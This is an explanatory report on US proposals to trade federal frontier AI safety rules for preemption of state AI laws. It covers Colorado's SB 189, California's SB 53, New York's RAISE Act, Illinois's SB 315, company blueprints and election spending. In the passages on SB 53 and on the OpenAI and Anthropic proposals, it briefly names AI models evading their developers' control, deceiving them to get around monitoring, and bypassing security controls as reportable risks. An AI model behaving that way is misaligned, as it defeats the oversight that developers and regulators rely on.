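# Federal preemption trades that treat state consumer AI laws and frontier AI safety rules separately

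## State AI laws and federal preemption

In the United States, both Congress and the state legislatures can make law about artificial intelligence (AI), and so far the states have made most of it. Federal preemption is when federal law overrides state law. Since 2025, AI companies, think tanks, members of Congress and the White House have proposed that Congress preempt some state AI laws. Many of these proposals include something in exchange, usually federal safety rules for the most advanced models. Some would preempt state rules on how businesses use AI to hire, lend and set prices. Others would keep those rules and preempt state rules on how the largest developers manage the risk of a catastrophe. Whether either is a good deal depends on how preemption clauses work and what the state laws require.

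### How preemption works

The Constitution's supremacy clause makes valid federal law prevail over state law. Congress can preempt state law expressly or by implication. In express preemption, a federal statute contains a clause that names the state laws it overrides. Field preemption requires no such clause. It applies when a court concludes that Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it left no room for state rules, even those that agree with federal law. Courts also set aside a state law that directly conflicts with a federal one, for instance because nobody could obey both. The dispute over AI has mostly concerned express clauses, so much of it is about how those clauses are worded.

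The wording of a preemption clause determines whether the federal rule is a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a paper for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, Alvarez (2025) cites the Clean Air Act as a model of a floor because it sets a national baseline and lets states adopt stronger protections. Suppose Congress gave AI developers 15 days to report a dangerous incident. A New York law that allows only 72 hours would remain in force if the federal rule were a floor, but a ceiling would override it and give developers everywhere 15 days.

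Drafters can also limit how much state law a clause preempts. Many clauses exempt generally applicable laws, meaning laws that do not single out AI, such as negligence, fraud or civil-rights law. With that exemption, a company that uses AI to cheat its customers is still liable under the state's fraud statute. A clause may also have a sunset, a date on which it expires, which limits the harm of a bad bargain because the states get their authority back. Advocates of AI preemption often cite the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which barred states from taxing internet access and had a sunset, but Alvarez replies that the act dealt with one well-defined activity, which AI is not. The preemption clause in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that two House members released in June 2026, would exempt generally applicable laws and expire after three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's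 *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

Unlike ordinary preemption, a moratorium pauses the states' power to regulate for some years, and Congress need not set a federal standard to replace state rules.

### Consumer AI laws: Colorado

Consumer AI laws address how AI affects the people who use it, or whose job applications, loans and insurance claims it scores. Colorado passed the first comprehensive one, SB 24-205, in 2024. Under its terms, if a Denver employer buys software to rank job applicants, the software company is the developer and the employer is the deployer.

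The developer and the employer both had to use reasonable care to protect applicants from algorithmic discrimination. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined this as the use of an AI system that results in unlawful differential treatment or impact, disfavoring people because of a trait such as race, sex or age. "Reasonable care" is vague, so a company that took certain steps was presumed to have used it. The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the official summary, lists those steps. The developer had to give the employer the documentation for an impact assessment, publish a statement on how it managed discrimination risk, and tell the attorney general within 90 days of learning that the system had probably discriminated. The employer had to run a risk-management program, complete the impact assessment and review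 the system every year. It also had to notify applicants, let them correct wrong data and offer an appeal, with human review where technically feasible.

The Colorado AI Act had limited support from the start. The House passed it 41 to 22. Governor Jared Polis complained of a "complex compliance regime" when he signed it, then formed a working group to revise it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The act's requirements were due to take effect in February 2026, but Colorado postponed them, then replaced the whole act before the attorney general had enforced it. The replacement, SB 26-189 (usually SB 189), passed the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on May 14, 2026.

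SB 189 drops the duty of care, the impact assessment and the risk-management program. In the same hiring example, the software company must now provide technical documentation on intended and known harmful uses, categories of training data, limitations, and instructions for monitoring and human review. The employer must post a clear notice that software plays a part in the decision. If it rejects an applicant, it has 30 days to explain the decision and the software's role in it. The applicant may then ask to see and correct personal data, and may ask for a human to reconsider, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have authority to overturn the result and may not simply defer to the software. These requirements apply only where the software's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

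SB 189 no longer requires anyone to look for discrimination. It leaves that to Colorado's existing civil-rights law and mainly adds disclosure and a chance for review. It also sets out how courts should divide fault between developer and deployer when an applicant sues under the older law, as the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) explains. If a federal trade preempted consumer AI laws but exempted generally applicable ones, the rejected applicant in Denver could still sue for discrimination. But she would lose the notice that software had ranked her, and without it she might never suspect that she had a case.

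Only the attorney general can enforce SB 189. Fines run up to $20,000 per violation, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026), and until 2030 a company generally gets 60 days to fix a violation first.

The duties begin on January 1, 2027, and the attorney general has to adopt rules by the same date. The office filed a first draft on August 11, 2026, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. A revised draft followed on October 6, and the rules were not final at the hearing on October 26. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that companies would see the final rules only shortly before having to follow them. The attorney general has offered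 to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. A lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, may delay enforcement further. Under an April 2026 court order, the state cannot pursue violations of the old act or its replacement that occur before the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction or in the 14 days after that ruling.

State consumer AI laws cover more than hiring and lending. Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act, which also takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires chatbot operators to estimate users' ages, disclose that the user is talking to a machine and maintain protocols for users at risk of suicide. A trade that preempted "consumer AI laws" without defining the term would preempt this act as well.

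### Frontier safety laws: California, New York and Illinois

Frontier safety laws require developers of the most advanced AI models to publish how they handle catastrophic risk, report on it or submit to audits of it. California's SB 53 was the first such law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it has been in force since January 1, 2026.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains or starts training such a model is a frontier developer. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue together with that of their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

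Catastrophic risk has a narrow meaning in the statute. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
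- carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Hiring software that discriminated against a million people would not count as a catastrophic risk under this definition. The two kinds of state law address almost entirely different harms, so a trade between them exchanges protection against some harms for protection against others.

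A developer with $2 billion in revenue that has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, for example, must publish a frontier AI framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The framework must cover the capability thresholds that would cause concern, the mitigations that follow, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and risks from using the model inside the company. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and justify any material change within 30 days. When it releases the model, it must publish a transparency report, including summaries of its risk assessments and their results. Every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risk from internal use.

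The developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of the model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even if no one is injured, as long as it happens outside a test designed to provoke the behavior and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

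The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for the smallest company in the "large" class. Developers may not retaliate against employees responsible for these risks who report serious dangers or violations.

The obvious gap in SB 53 is that developers write their own frameworks. The law requires a developer to follow its framework and punishes false statements about compliance, but it sets no level of safety that a model must meet and gives no official the power to stop a release. The legislature gave a modest reason for acting: the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily, but their reporting was not consistent or sufficient. SB 53 gives this practice legal force and a schedule.

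New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) ended up similar to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on changes, and her signing memorandum objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments she signed on March 27, 2026 addressed her concerns by aligning the act with California's. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists the remaining differences in incident response, ownership disclosure, penalties and oversight. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement and renew it every two years, and a repeat violation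 can cost $3 million.

New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services with power to write rules, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office may matter more than the numbers in the law, because it can fill in the law's requirements without going back to the legislature. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

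Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its framework and audit duties do not start until January 1, 2028. Its thresholds match California's, and its 72-hour deadline and penalties match New York's. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes further than those states' laws by requiring each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor gets access to unredacted material, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

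The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, which includes following its own framework, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The act does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework would prevent a catastrophe. Still, it is the first American law to require a check by someone outside the company. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), few firms are likely to have both the required independence and expertise in the short term.

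The usual argument for preemption, that companies face a patchwork of fifty state rulebooks, is currently weak for frontier AI laws. Latham & Watkins, which advises companies on compliance, expects programs built for California and New York to accommodate Illinois with "only modest adjustments", apart from the audit requirement. Dougherty (2026), reporting for Capitol News Illinois, describes the three states' laws as a state-driven national standard, and Illinois lawmakers estimate that these states make up roughly 40 percent of the US AI market.

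California may accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. Illinois would accept a federal substitute for its whole act, provided the substitute also requires independent audits. A strong enough federal law could therefore spare developers much duplicate paperwork without preempting state law. Both legislatures also chose uniform rules within their own states, barring cities and counties from separately regulating frontier developers' catastrophic risks.

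### The moratorium of 2025

Congress first tried to preempt nearly all state AI laws without offering anything in return. In 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into the budget bill that became the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The moratorium would have barred states from enforcing laws that restricted or regulated AI, including automated systems that help make decisions about people, but would have spared laws that "facilitate" AI. Alvarez argues that the definitions were broad enough to cover almost any computational tool, and that the moratorium would arguably have applied to Minnesota's and Texas's bans on political deepfakes shortly before elections. The House version exempted criminal law, but Senator Ted Cruz's version did not, so it might have blocked a Utah law against AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

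Republicans put the moratorium in a reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by simple majority but which cannot include provisions that have too little to do with the budget. To fit the rules, Cruz tied the moratorium to federal grants from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program. His text concerned $500 million of new money, but critics read it as putting the program's full $42.5 billion at risk. Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, then agreed to shorten the moratorium from ten years to five. Blackburn soon abandoned the compromise, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium from the bill.

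Alvarez, who opposes preemption, says that the moratorium failed in that vote because of how its sponsors had drafted it to fit reconciliation, not because almost all senators oppose a ban on state AI laws. There is still pressure for preemption. Large AI companies and their trade associations asked for it, and some smaller firms worry about the cost of complying with different rules in different states, a concern that Alvarez concedes may have some basis.

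The defeat did change what supporters of preemption would have to offer. Outside reconciliation, a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, more than either party has, so preemption needs support from both. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 targeted state AI laws, but a president cannot repeal a state law by order, and a lasting national rule still has to come from Congress. Blackburn's explanation of her reversal shows what a senator might want in return. She objected to preemption without federal protections for children online and for privacy. Until Congress passed them, she said, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens."

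### Two kinds of trade

Frontier safety rules became the most common offer in preemption deals, and two kinds of trade have developed around them. In a consumer-law trade, Congress preempts states' AI-specific consumer laws and enacts frontier safety rules. Businesses get relief from laws like Colorado's, and legislators worried about catastrophic risk get national rules they might not win otherwise. But the people who give up state consumer laws are not the people who asked for frontier rules. Blackburn, for example, wanted protections for children and privacy, which a frontier AI framework does not provide.

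In a frontier-law trade, Congress enacts frontier safety rules and preempts state frontier safety or model-development laws, while states keep their consumer laws. Because the federal rules cover the same subject as the state laws they replace, a senator with Blackburn's concerns has less to object to. The debate is then over whether the federal rules are as strong as those state laws, including the Illinois audit requirement. Developers gain less from this trade because the three state laws are already similar, though it protects them from laws that more states might pass.

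The boundary between state consumer AI laws and frontier AI safety rules is unclear. Frontier-law trades tend to draw it between development (building, training and testing a model) and deployment (releasing, selling or using it). The Future of Privacy Forum points out that many state laws cover both. A chatbot law that governs how a company offers its product is easy to place, but one that requires changes to how the company trains the model is much harder. Even SB 189 requires developers to document training data. The table therefore shows the trades as if the boundary were clear, with the 2025 moratorium for comparison.

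| Deal | State laws that go | State laws that stay | What Congress enacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium | Nearly all laws restricting AI, for ten years (later five) | Mainly laws that "facilitate" AI | Nothing |
| Consumer-law trade with a federal floor | Consumer AI laws, such as Colorado's SB 189 | Frontier safety laws; generally applicable laws | Frontier safety rules that states may exceed |
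| Consumer-law trade with a federal ceiling | Consumer AI laws, and frontier safety laws stricter than the federal rules | Generally applicable laws | Frontier safety rules that states may not exceed |
| Frontier-law trade | Frontier safety laws: SB 53, the RAISE Act, SB 315 | Consumer AI laws; generally applicable laws | Frontier safety rules in place of the states' own |

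## What AI developers and investors have offered in exchange for preemption

AI companies have mostly asked for versions of the frontier-law trade. OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz each asked Congress to override state rules on the development or security of advanced models, and Anthropic has stated the conditions under which it would accept this. None of the four made overriding laws like Colorado's its main request, perhaps because those laws fall mostly on the employers, lenders and insurers that use AI. The companies disagree much more about what Congress should enact in return.

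### OpenAI

OpenAI made its first offer on March 13, 2025, when the White House was collecting ideas for an AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025), the company's policy chief, proposed a partnership with the Commerce Department that AI companies could join on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". The government would test participants' models, share classified intelligence about threats and make it easier for them to get federal contracts. It would also shield participants from liability and from state rules "that focus on frontier model security". Lehane's example was SB 1047, a California safety bill that Newsom had vetoed in 2024.

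Lehane's proposal would have preempted state frontier laws in exchange for almost no federal obligations. A company could volunteer for testing, learn that its model was dangerous and release it anyway, because he proposed no duty to act on the results. He was less clear about consumer AI laws. The preemption he proposed covered only frontier security, but he also complained of "781 and counting" state AI bills, at a time when states were considering measures on everything from deepfakes to bias, according to Insurance Journal (2025). He told an interviewer that part of the reward for volunteering should be avoiding "the state stuff".

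In August 2025, while California was debating SB 53, Lehane sent Newsom a letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), asking the state to count a developer's adherence to federal or international frameworks as compliance with state law. This approach required no act of Congress. California would keep its statute, and developers would avoid doing the same work twice.

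By June 2026 OpenAI had reversed its position and supported binding federal rules. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a federal law that would require companies to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents and secure unreleased model weights. Large developers would also have to hire an outside auditor every year. Most of these duties come from the California, New York and Illinois laws, which OpenAI wants Congress to build on. Under this approach, which the company calls "reverse federalism," states pass similar laws first and Congress then adopts them for the whole country.

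The blueprint would also require the most capable models to be evaluated before release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. If CAISI found that a model gave serious help to someone making a bioweapon, the developer would have to publish the finding and its own response, but would still decide whether to release the model.

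In return, Congress would preempt state laws that "seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks", but only with the federal framework in place. OpenAI's examples of subjects that states would keep include youth protection, electricity and environmental policy, and AI education, but not hiring or lending. The list is not exhaustive, so laws like SB 189 would probably survive, but nothing in the blueprint rules out preempting them.

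In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI's blueprint far exceeded expectations, but that the details of implementation would matter a lot. OpenAI may have changed its approach partly because its bargaining position had worsened. In March 2025 no state had a frontier safety law in force, so the public had little to lose from a voluntary federal scheme. By June 2026 California was enforcing SB 53 and New York had enacted the RAISE Act, and a voluntary scheme that replaced them would obviously have been weaker.

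OpenAI asked for more in September, calling for "mandatory, capability-based" national regulation and promising to keep supporting state bills until Congress acted (Lehane, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* lists the duties it wanted, including monitoring models for misalignment (behavior that departs from what the developer intended), giving prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls, and passing alignment evaluations before deployment. The evaluation requirement could go well beyond the June blueprint, depending on who decides whether a model has passed. OpenAI also backed four California bills. Newsom has signed two, on independent evaluation and on AI auditors, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

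### Anthropic

Anthropic opposed the 2025 moratorium. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in the *New York Times* that June for a federal transparency standard instead. The next month the company published its own proposal, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), which it said could apply at the federal, state or international level. Anthropic did not offer the proposal in exchange for preemption.

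The 2025 proposal would have set binding but light requirements. It would have covered developers with roughly $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual research or capital spending, according to PPC Land. They would have had to publish a framework for how they assess major risks. Anthropic did not want the government to set safety standards. "Rigid government-imposed standards would be especially counterproductive", it wrote, because evaluation methods go out of date within months (quoted in Axios, 2025). SB 53 followed a similar approach, and Anthropic endorsed it while continuing to favor a federal framework.

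Anthropic moved a long way from that position in June 2026. Its Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026) covers biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate those risks. A covered developer would publish a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator with access to the unredacted report and the developer's most capable models would then publish a review, including any disagreement with the developer's risk estimate. The evaluator would have a broader role than the auditor under Illinois's SB 315, who checks compliance and internal controls.

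Anthropic also wants governments to be able to "block or deter" the release of models that pose significant catastrophic risks. Its options include letting an agency fine the developer, forbid further releases until the developer corrects a violation or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, Congress might require the agency to go to court for these remedies. In the bioweapon example, some versions of Anthropic's plan would let the government stop the release, but OpenAI's June blueprint rules that out.

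Anthropic has published the strictest terms for preemption of any of these companies. It says Congress should preempt state law only if it enacts a "rigorous federal regime" that meets or exceeds the strongest measures in Anthropic's framework for catastrophic risk. Even then, Congress should preempt only the functions it has taken over, such as testing covered models or licensing evaluators. Courts should not infer wider preemption and should resolve ambiguities in the states' favor. Consumer AI laws would therefore remain in force, and people could still bring ordinary lawsuits. For example, if a model that had passed a federal evaluation helped someone poison a city's water, victims could sue under state negligence law, and the developer could not use its compliance as a safe harbor.

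These terms are somewhat flexible, because the power to block models is a set of options and Anthropic says that governments could begin with a "lighter-touch model". The framework does not settle whether a federal law with audits and fines, but no power to stop a release, would be enough to earn preemption.

### Andreessen Horowitz and Google

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI startups and says it speaks for them, published *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* in late 2025. By then, nearly 300 state lawmakers had signed a letter against efforts to curtail state AI laws, according to The Daily Upside. The firm proposes that Congress regulate model development while states police harmful uses of AI, including in consumer protection, civil rights, children's safety and mental health. SB 53 and the other frontier safety laws would presumably be preempted, since they regulate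 developers.

In their place a16z suggests a short label of "AI model facts". Developers of the more powerful base models would disclose:

- who built the model;
- when they released it and what period its training data covers;
- its intended uses and the kinds of input and output it supports;
- the languages it supports;
- its terms of service or license.

A developer could complete this label truthfully without saying whether the model can help someone build a weapon. The firm also suggests that a federal technical office might test models for such capabilities, but it does not propose requiring developers to assess or reduce catastrophic risk or to report incidents. This bargain gives up more frontier protection for less in return than any other that companies have put in writing since the first state frontier law passed.

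In another essay, a16z would leave laws on models' "design, construction, and performance" to Congress. The word "performance" could cover how models are used as well as how they are developed. For example, Colorado requires chatbot operators to have suicide protocols. This is a rule on use, and the roadmap supports such protocols, but a company fighting the requirement in court could call it a rule on performance.

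Andreessen Horowitz mainly argues that differing state laws may burden large companies but can cripple startups, which have to take engineers off product work to comply. This is a fair point about consumer AI laws, which may reach a small company selling hiring software in several states, but a poor argument against the existing frontier safety laws, whose heavier duties apply only to large developers. The firm's proposal would keep most of the laws that burden startups and remove those that largely exempt them. Its argument for preempting frontier safety laws therefore depends on the possibility that future state laws will regulate smaller developers.

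Google made a request of similar scope in its submission for the AI Action Plan, asking for policy that would "preempt a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules on frontier AI development", TechTarget reported. Under that wording, Colorado's rules for employers would survive.

The table compares the fuller proposals.

| Company and date | Frontier safety laws | Consumer AI laws | Federal duty on developers |
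|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2025 | Preempted for companies that volunteer | Criticized, but outside the proposed preemption | Voluntary |
| Anthropic, July 2025 | No preemption requested | No preemption requested | Binding disclosure |
| Andreessen Horowitz, late 2025 | Preempted | Kept where they police harmful uses | Binding but thin |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Preempted with a federal framework in place | Probably kept; hiring and lending not mentioned | Binding audits and testing; no power to block release |
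| Anthropic, June 2026 | Preempted only by a federal law as strong as its own proposal | Kept | Binding audits and testing; options for blocking release |

### Positions on the bills in Congress

Companies have been more cautious about actual bills. The first was the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. OpenAI gave it qualified support on July 15 in Lehane (2026), *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, calling the sponsors' work "a productive step forward" and many of the draft's provisions "worthy of support". Lehane also reported constructive conversations with Senate and House leaders about national frontier rules, but did not endorse a Senate text.

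According to The American Bazaar (2026), Anthropic told Congress on June 10 not to block state AI rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, and asked for independent safety tests of the most powerful models.

In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a revised bill with narrower preemption. A few days later Trahan published *What They're Saying*, a collection of favorable comments from people at policy institutes, advocacy groups and organizations that promote independent auditing. It quotes no AI developers, nor Andreessen Horowitz. This does not show that the companies oppose the bill, but Trahan would have had good reason to include an endorsement from OpenAI or Google if she had one. TechNet, a trade group of technology executives, responded to the new bill by praising the earlier draft as "a constructive starting point".

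### Political spending

Companies and their executives have also tried to influence who sits in Congress, mostly through two networks of super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, it wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are among the largest donors. The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not go to elections.

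Stan reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 midterms. Larger totals in the press usually include the cryptocurrency industry. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026), for instance, gives $250 million for the two industries together, about $170 million of it from crypto.

The most expensive contest was about a frontier safety law, New York's RAISE Act. Alex Bores, a state assemblymember who co-wrote the act, ran in the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge, counting from federal filings, gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of what voters thought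 of the act.

On June 2 OpenAI named the RAISE Act as part of the foundation for federal law. That same month, a network that its president, Greg Brockman, helped to fund was trying to end the career of one of the act's authors. Brockman's donations are not company policy, but a legislator deciding whether to trust OpenAI's offer could hardly ignore them. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the purpose of such spending as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. That aim is broader than Andreessen Horowitz's roadmap, which would leave many state laws alone.

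The spending achieved less than its donors hoped. Shortly before the election, Sledge found that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. He and the observers he interviewed linked this to public anger over data centers and jobs. Leading the Future's largest expenditure in a competitive general election was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races also lost. Leading the Future ended the cycle with just over $20 million, and in October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

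### The charge that developers want a weak federal rule

Critics suspect that developers want federal law mainly to block state regulation. A company could support a federal ceiling that requires only what it already does, and states could then not require more. *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*, from the consumer group Public Citizen, made this charge against the draft Great American AI Act, calling it "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating".

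The charge fits both OpenAI's voluntary scheme of 2025 and the label that Andreessen Horowitz proposed well. The evidence on OpenAI since then is mixed. In April 2026 it backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would limit developers' liability for disasters such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. The limit would protect developers that had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). Two months later OpenAI wrote in its blueprint that liability law should not provide "blanket safe harbors". The two positions are compatible, since the Illinois protection had conditions. But the reporting condition would require little more of OpenAI, because SB 53 already requires it to publish such reports.

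Protection can also be weak if preemption takes effect too early. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the FRONTIER Act would preempt state laws immediately, although the federal system of outside auditors would take years to build. OpenAI's blueprint would avoid this gap if Congress followed its wording literally and waited for the federal framework before preempting any state laws.

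The developers reply that differing state rules make everyone less safe. In his July statement, Lehane argues that a patchwork of rules is hard for regulators to enforce and draws engineers and money away from safety work. He adds that states should not have to make national security decisions or carry out highly technical reviews, because federal experts have classified information and better facilities for that work.

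The argument from federal expertise is stronger than the argument from conflicting state laws, because no state can easily match federal knowledge of biological weapons or foreign hackers. Obeying one existing frontier safety law rarely means breaking another. For example, a developer that reports every incident by the shortest deadline in any state meets every state's deadline. Duplicate paperwork is a reason for a common federal standard but a weak reason to accept a lower one.

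OpenAI's support for new California laws counts against the shield charge, because each state law raises the level that a federal replacement has to match. But when OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to add rules to SB 53, Fortune (2026) raised the possibility of a regulatory moat, meaning rules that a rich company can meet more easily than its competitors. A federal rule could be too weak to restrain OpenAI and still be expensive for a smaller rival, though high revenue thresholds like those in the state laws would limit the cost to smaller companies.

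## Dean Ball's and Anton Leicht's proposals: federal frontier rules in exchange for limits on state AI laws

AI companies mostly asked Congress to override state frontier safety laws and leave consumer AI laws alone. In autumn 2025, Dean Ball and Anton Leicht argued for a wider deal in which Congress would pass frontier safety rules and states would also lose some power over subjects such as discrimination, pricing and mental health. Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, drafted a bill. Leicht, a fellow at the think tank Carnegie, made the political case for making such a deal quickly, though he wanted stronger safety rules than Ball had offered.

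### What Ball's bill would require

Ball's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* would require some developers to publish documents about safety and how their models should behave. It would also restrict state AI laws for three years, while the publication requirement would not expire.

A developer that had spent at least $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the previous 36 months would have to publish a safety and security framework. The framework would explain how the developer tests for catastrophic risk, which results would worry it, and when it would stop training a model or decline to release one. It would also cover the security of unreleased model weights, incident handling, and risks from models used only internally. The developer could redact trade secrets and sensitive security details if it explained why, but would have to keep an unredacted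 copy for five years.

The other document, a model specification, describes how the developer intends its model to behave. A developer would have to publish one if its AI products averaged 25 million or more monthly users in the United States and minors might foreseeably use them. So would a developer of any size whose language model was designed mainly for children. The specification would list the limits that no customer can override and explain whose instructions prevail when they conflict, such as those of a school that has licensed a chatbot and a pupil using it. An annex would describe the protections for minors, how the company checks ages, and the evidence from testing. The bill sets no standard for any of this, so a company that did almost nothing to protect children could comply by disclosing that fact.

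Ball explained the separate triggers in *Be It Enacted*, a post on his newsletter Hyperdimensional. Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, probably has enough users to have to publish a specification but spends too little on research to need a safety framework. Safe Superintelligence would need a safety framework but not a specification, because it spends heavily on research and plans to sell nothing until it has built a superintelligent system. The heavier duties in California's SB 53 depend on revenue, so a company like that could avoid them for years. On this point, Ball's bill fits the risk better.

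### Why Ball relies on the common law

Ball would leave accountability for harm mostly to the common law, the rules on negligence and similar wrongs that judges have developed case by case. If a chatbot's advice injures someone, the victim can ask a court whether the developer took reasonable care, even if no legislature foresaw the accident. Ball thinks this remedy already works better against AI companies than it did against websites. Section 230, a federal statute, shields internet services from most liability for what their users post, and in his view AI systems have no comparable shield. But his bill would not change Section 230, so if courts extended the shield to chatbots, the bill would not restore the remedy his approach relies on.

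The bill would have courts consider how a developer distributed its model and who had "material control" when the harm occurred. A company can switch off a model it runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies of a model whose weights it has published. Although the bill creates no presumption either way, a judge who followed this instruction would have some reason to be more lenient toward a company that published its weights.

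The common law compensates people after they are injured. That is reasonable for bad tax advice but inadequate for an engineered pandemic, because victims could not collect more than the developer owned. Ball does treat catastrophic risk differently. He argues that evidence of frontier models helping with cyberattacks and synthetic biology justifies "modest policy action", but that rules telling developers how to reduce the risk would cause more problems than they solved. His bill would therefore let developers choose their own methods and require them to describe those methods in a public framework. It does not expressly require them to follow the framework, although the Federal Trade Commission, which would enforce the act, might treat a broken public promise as deception.

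### The three-year restriction on states

For three years, states would be unable to "adopt or enforce" laws that put "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in four areas: algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure mandates and mental health. The restriction would apply only to obligations that regulate the development, training, evaluation or release of a model. States could still regulate how other people deploy and use AI, and apply their general laws to developers.

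Ball drew the line at developers because state rules on them can affect people in other states. A rule for therapists in Ohio affects therapists there, but a rule that makes a developer retrain its model probably changes the product for the whole country, since no company wants to maintain fifty versions. Ball objects to states making developers change their systems "simply to serve customers in the state". He would let states keep AI out of their schools and bar their own agencies from buying particular systems.

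He admits that preemption usually suits subjects where lawmakers already agree on the rules, a point he credits to the lawyer Charlie Bullock, and that they don't agree on the rules for AI. He wants it anyway because he thinks the states were legislating faster than anyone could learn. He argues that even if their laws never conflicted, the number of them would distract developers and slow the technology. This reasoning supports a pause on state laws, which is consistent with the three-year limit.

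### How the wording would apply to state laws

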